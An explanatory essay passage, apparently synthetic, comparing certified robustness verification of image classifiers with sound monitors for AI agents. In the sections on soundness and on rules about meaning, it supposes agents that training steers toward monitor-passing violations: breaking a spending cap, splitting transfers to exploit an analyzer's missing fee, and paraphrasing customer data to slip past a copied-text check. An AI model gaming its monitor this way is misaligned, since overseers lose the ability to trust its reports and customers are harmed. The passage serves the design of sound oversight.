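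Training in 2026 still relies mainly on the loose intervals from IBP, but the leading methods combine them with adversarial training, in which an attack program searches for harmful changes to each image and the network learns from the ones it finds. Because an attack may underestimate the worst error, which IBP overestimates, the combination is not a sound bound, but it usually produces more accurate networks than IBP alone.

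Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, first trained a teacher network against attacks only. They then trained a student network of the same design to imitate the teacher's answers while reducing the IBP error. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. A change of 2/255 means two steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

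| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

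The teachers' zeros come from a small check in which the verifier failed to prove anything about the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Like the alarm on program A, they show only that the proof failed, not that the teachers are fragile. For the first student, the share of images that no permitted change can make it misclassify must be between 65.08% and 68.39%. Ordinary accuracy fell by 9 percentage points, and by almost 20 at 8/255.

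Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Baader, Mirman and Vechev put the best certified accuracy in 2019 at 32.04%. The student reaches 35.84%, and plain IBP with better settings reaches 35.28%. SortNet, a network with a specialised design, reaches 40.39%. Kaulen and colleagues also found that progress has stalled for larger changes, where older methods remain competitive. For smaller changes, they found that newer methods had more potential than earlier studies had shown.

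### Why soundness survives training

Suppose an agent could write 10,000 different programs for a task. A monitor accepts 5,000 of them, and 5 of those break the spending cap. If the agent picks an accepted program at random, it will break the cap one time in a thousand. Now suppose training rewards fast delivery, and the 5 programs that break the cap are the fastest because they pay for express shipping. Successful training will lead the agent to one of those 5, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

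A sound monitor accepts only compliant programs, however the agent came to choose them, so training cannot produce a violation that passes. Training can still make the agent less useful, because an agent that never orders anything passes every spending check. The company therefore has to measure completed tasks as well as alarms.

An attack used to test an image classifier is like a monitor, because it can miss failures. Melis and colleagues note that networks trained against one attack often do worse against stronger or adaptive ones. A certificate doesn't have this weakness, even if the training used unsound bounds, because a sound verifier checks the finished network. A company could similarly train its agents with a fast, rough score and use the sound analyzer for acceptance.

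Researchers also adapt their methods to a fixed test. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers commonly choose training settings using the same test images on which they then report certified accuracy. When Kaulen's team chose settings on separate images, the results on the test images were always worse. The proofs about individual test images remain valid, but the published percentages overestimated certified accuracy on new images. A measured error rate can become unreliable in the same way if a company keeps adjusting its agents against the same test cases.

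Training can also teach an agent to exploit a false assumption in a soundness proof. If the payment analyzer leaves out the fee of 15 per transfer, an agent rewarded for fast delivery may learn to split its orders into many small transfers. Each program passes, but the fees push the real total over the cap.

Rounding poses a similar problem for neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the numbers in a network. In borderline cases, the software that runs the network can affect whether an input counts as a violation. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) accounts for rounding by using intervals that are sound for rounded arithmetic.

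A verifier's soundness also depends on its code. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote most of the competition's second-placed tool, Vibecheck, over two months. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a correct one, which penalises unsound tools heavily but doesn't prove the others sound. A company should have stronger evidence of soundness than a good competition score before it trains agents against an analyzer.

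### How far the comparison with agents goes

The properties in these experiments are much narrower than most rules for agents. A certificate covers only small changes to the pixels of one image, so a new photograph of the same object needs its own proof. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, adds that until very recently these methods worked on only a few types of network.

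The networks are also small. One of the competition's benchmarks uses two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models but have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The permitted change is 1/255. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its tests change only a single pixel. Some work has moved to text. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests interval bounds on document classifiers when words may be replaced by synonyms. The property is still that a classification stays the same, which is far simpler than a rule against misleading customers.

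The comparison fits the spending cap better because the cap has an exact definition and the company can analyze each program the agent writes without proving anything about the language model that wrote it. Training might teach the agent to write split orders as a single payment divided between two suppliers, which the interval analyzer accepts, and this adaptation would be harmless and useful.

The puzzle of loose intervals probably doesn't apply here. It arises because training follows the slope of the analyzer's bounds as the network's weights change, and an agent that learns only from whether its programs pass doesn't use those slopes. The experiments therefore give the company no reason to prefer a coarse analyzer, and a finer one would let the agent choose from a larger set of harmless programs.

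The comparison is weakest for rules about meaning. Suppose the company replaces "never reveal personal data" with "never send text copied from the customer file". An analyzer could be sound for the second rule, in which case training could not produce an accepted email that breaks it. But an agent rewarded for detailed answers might learn to describe a customer in its own words, as "the baker opposite the station who is behind on her payments". The proof that the email contains no copied text would be correct, but the email would still reveal personal data. Nobody could detect this from the alarm count, so someone would have to read a sample of the accepted emails.
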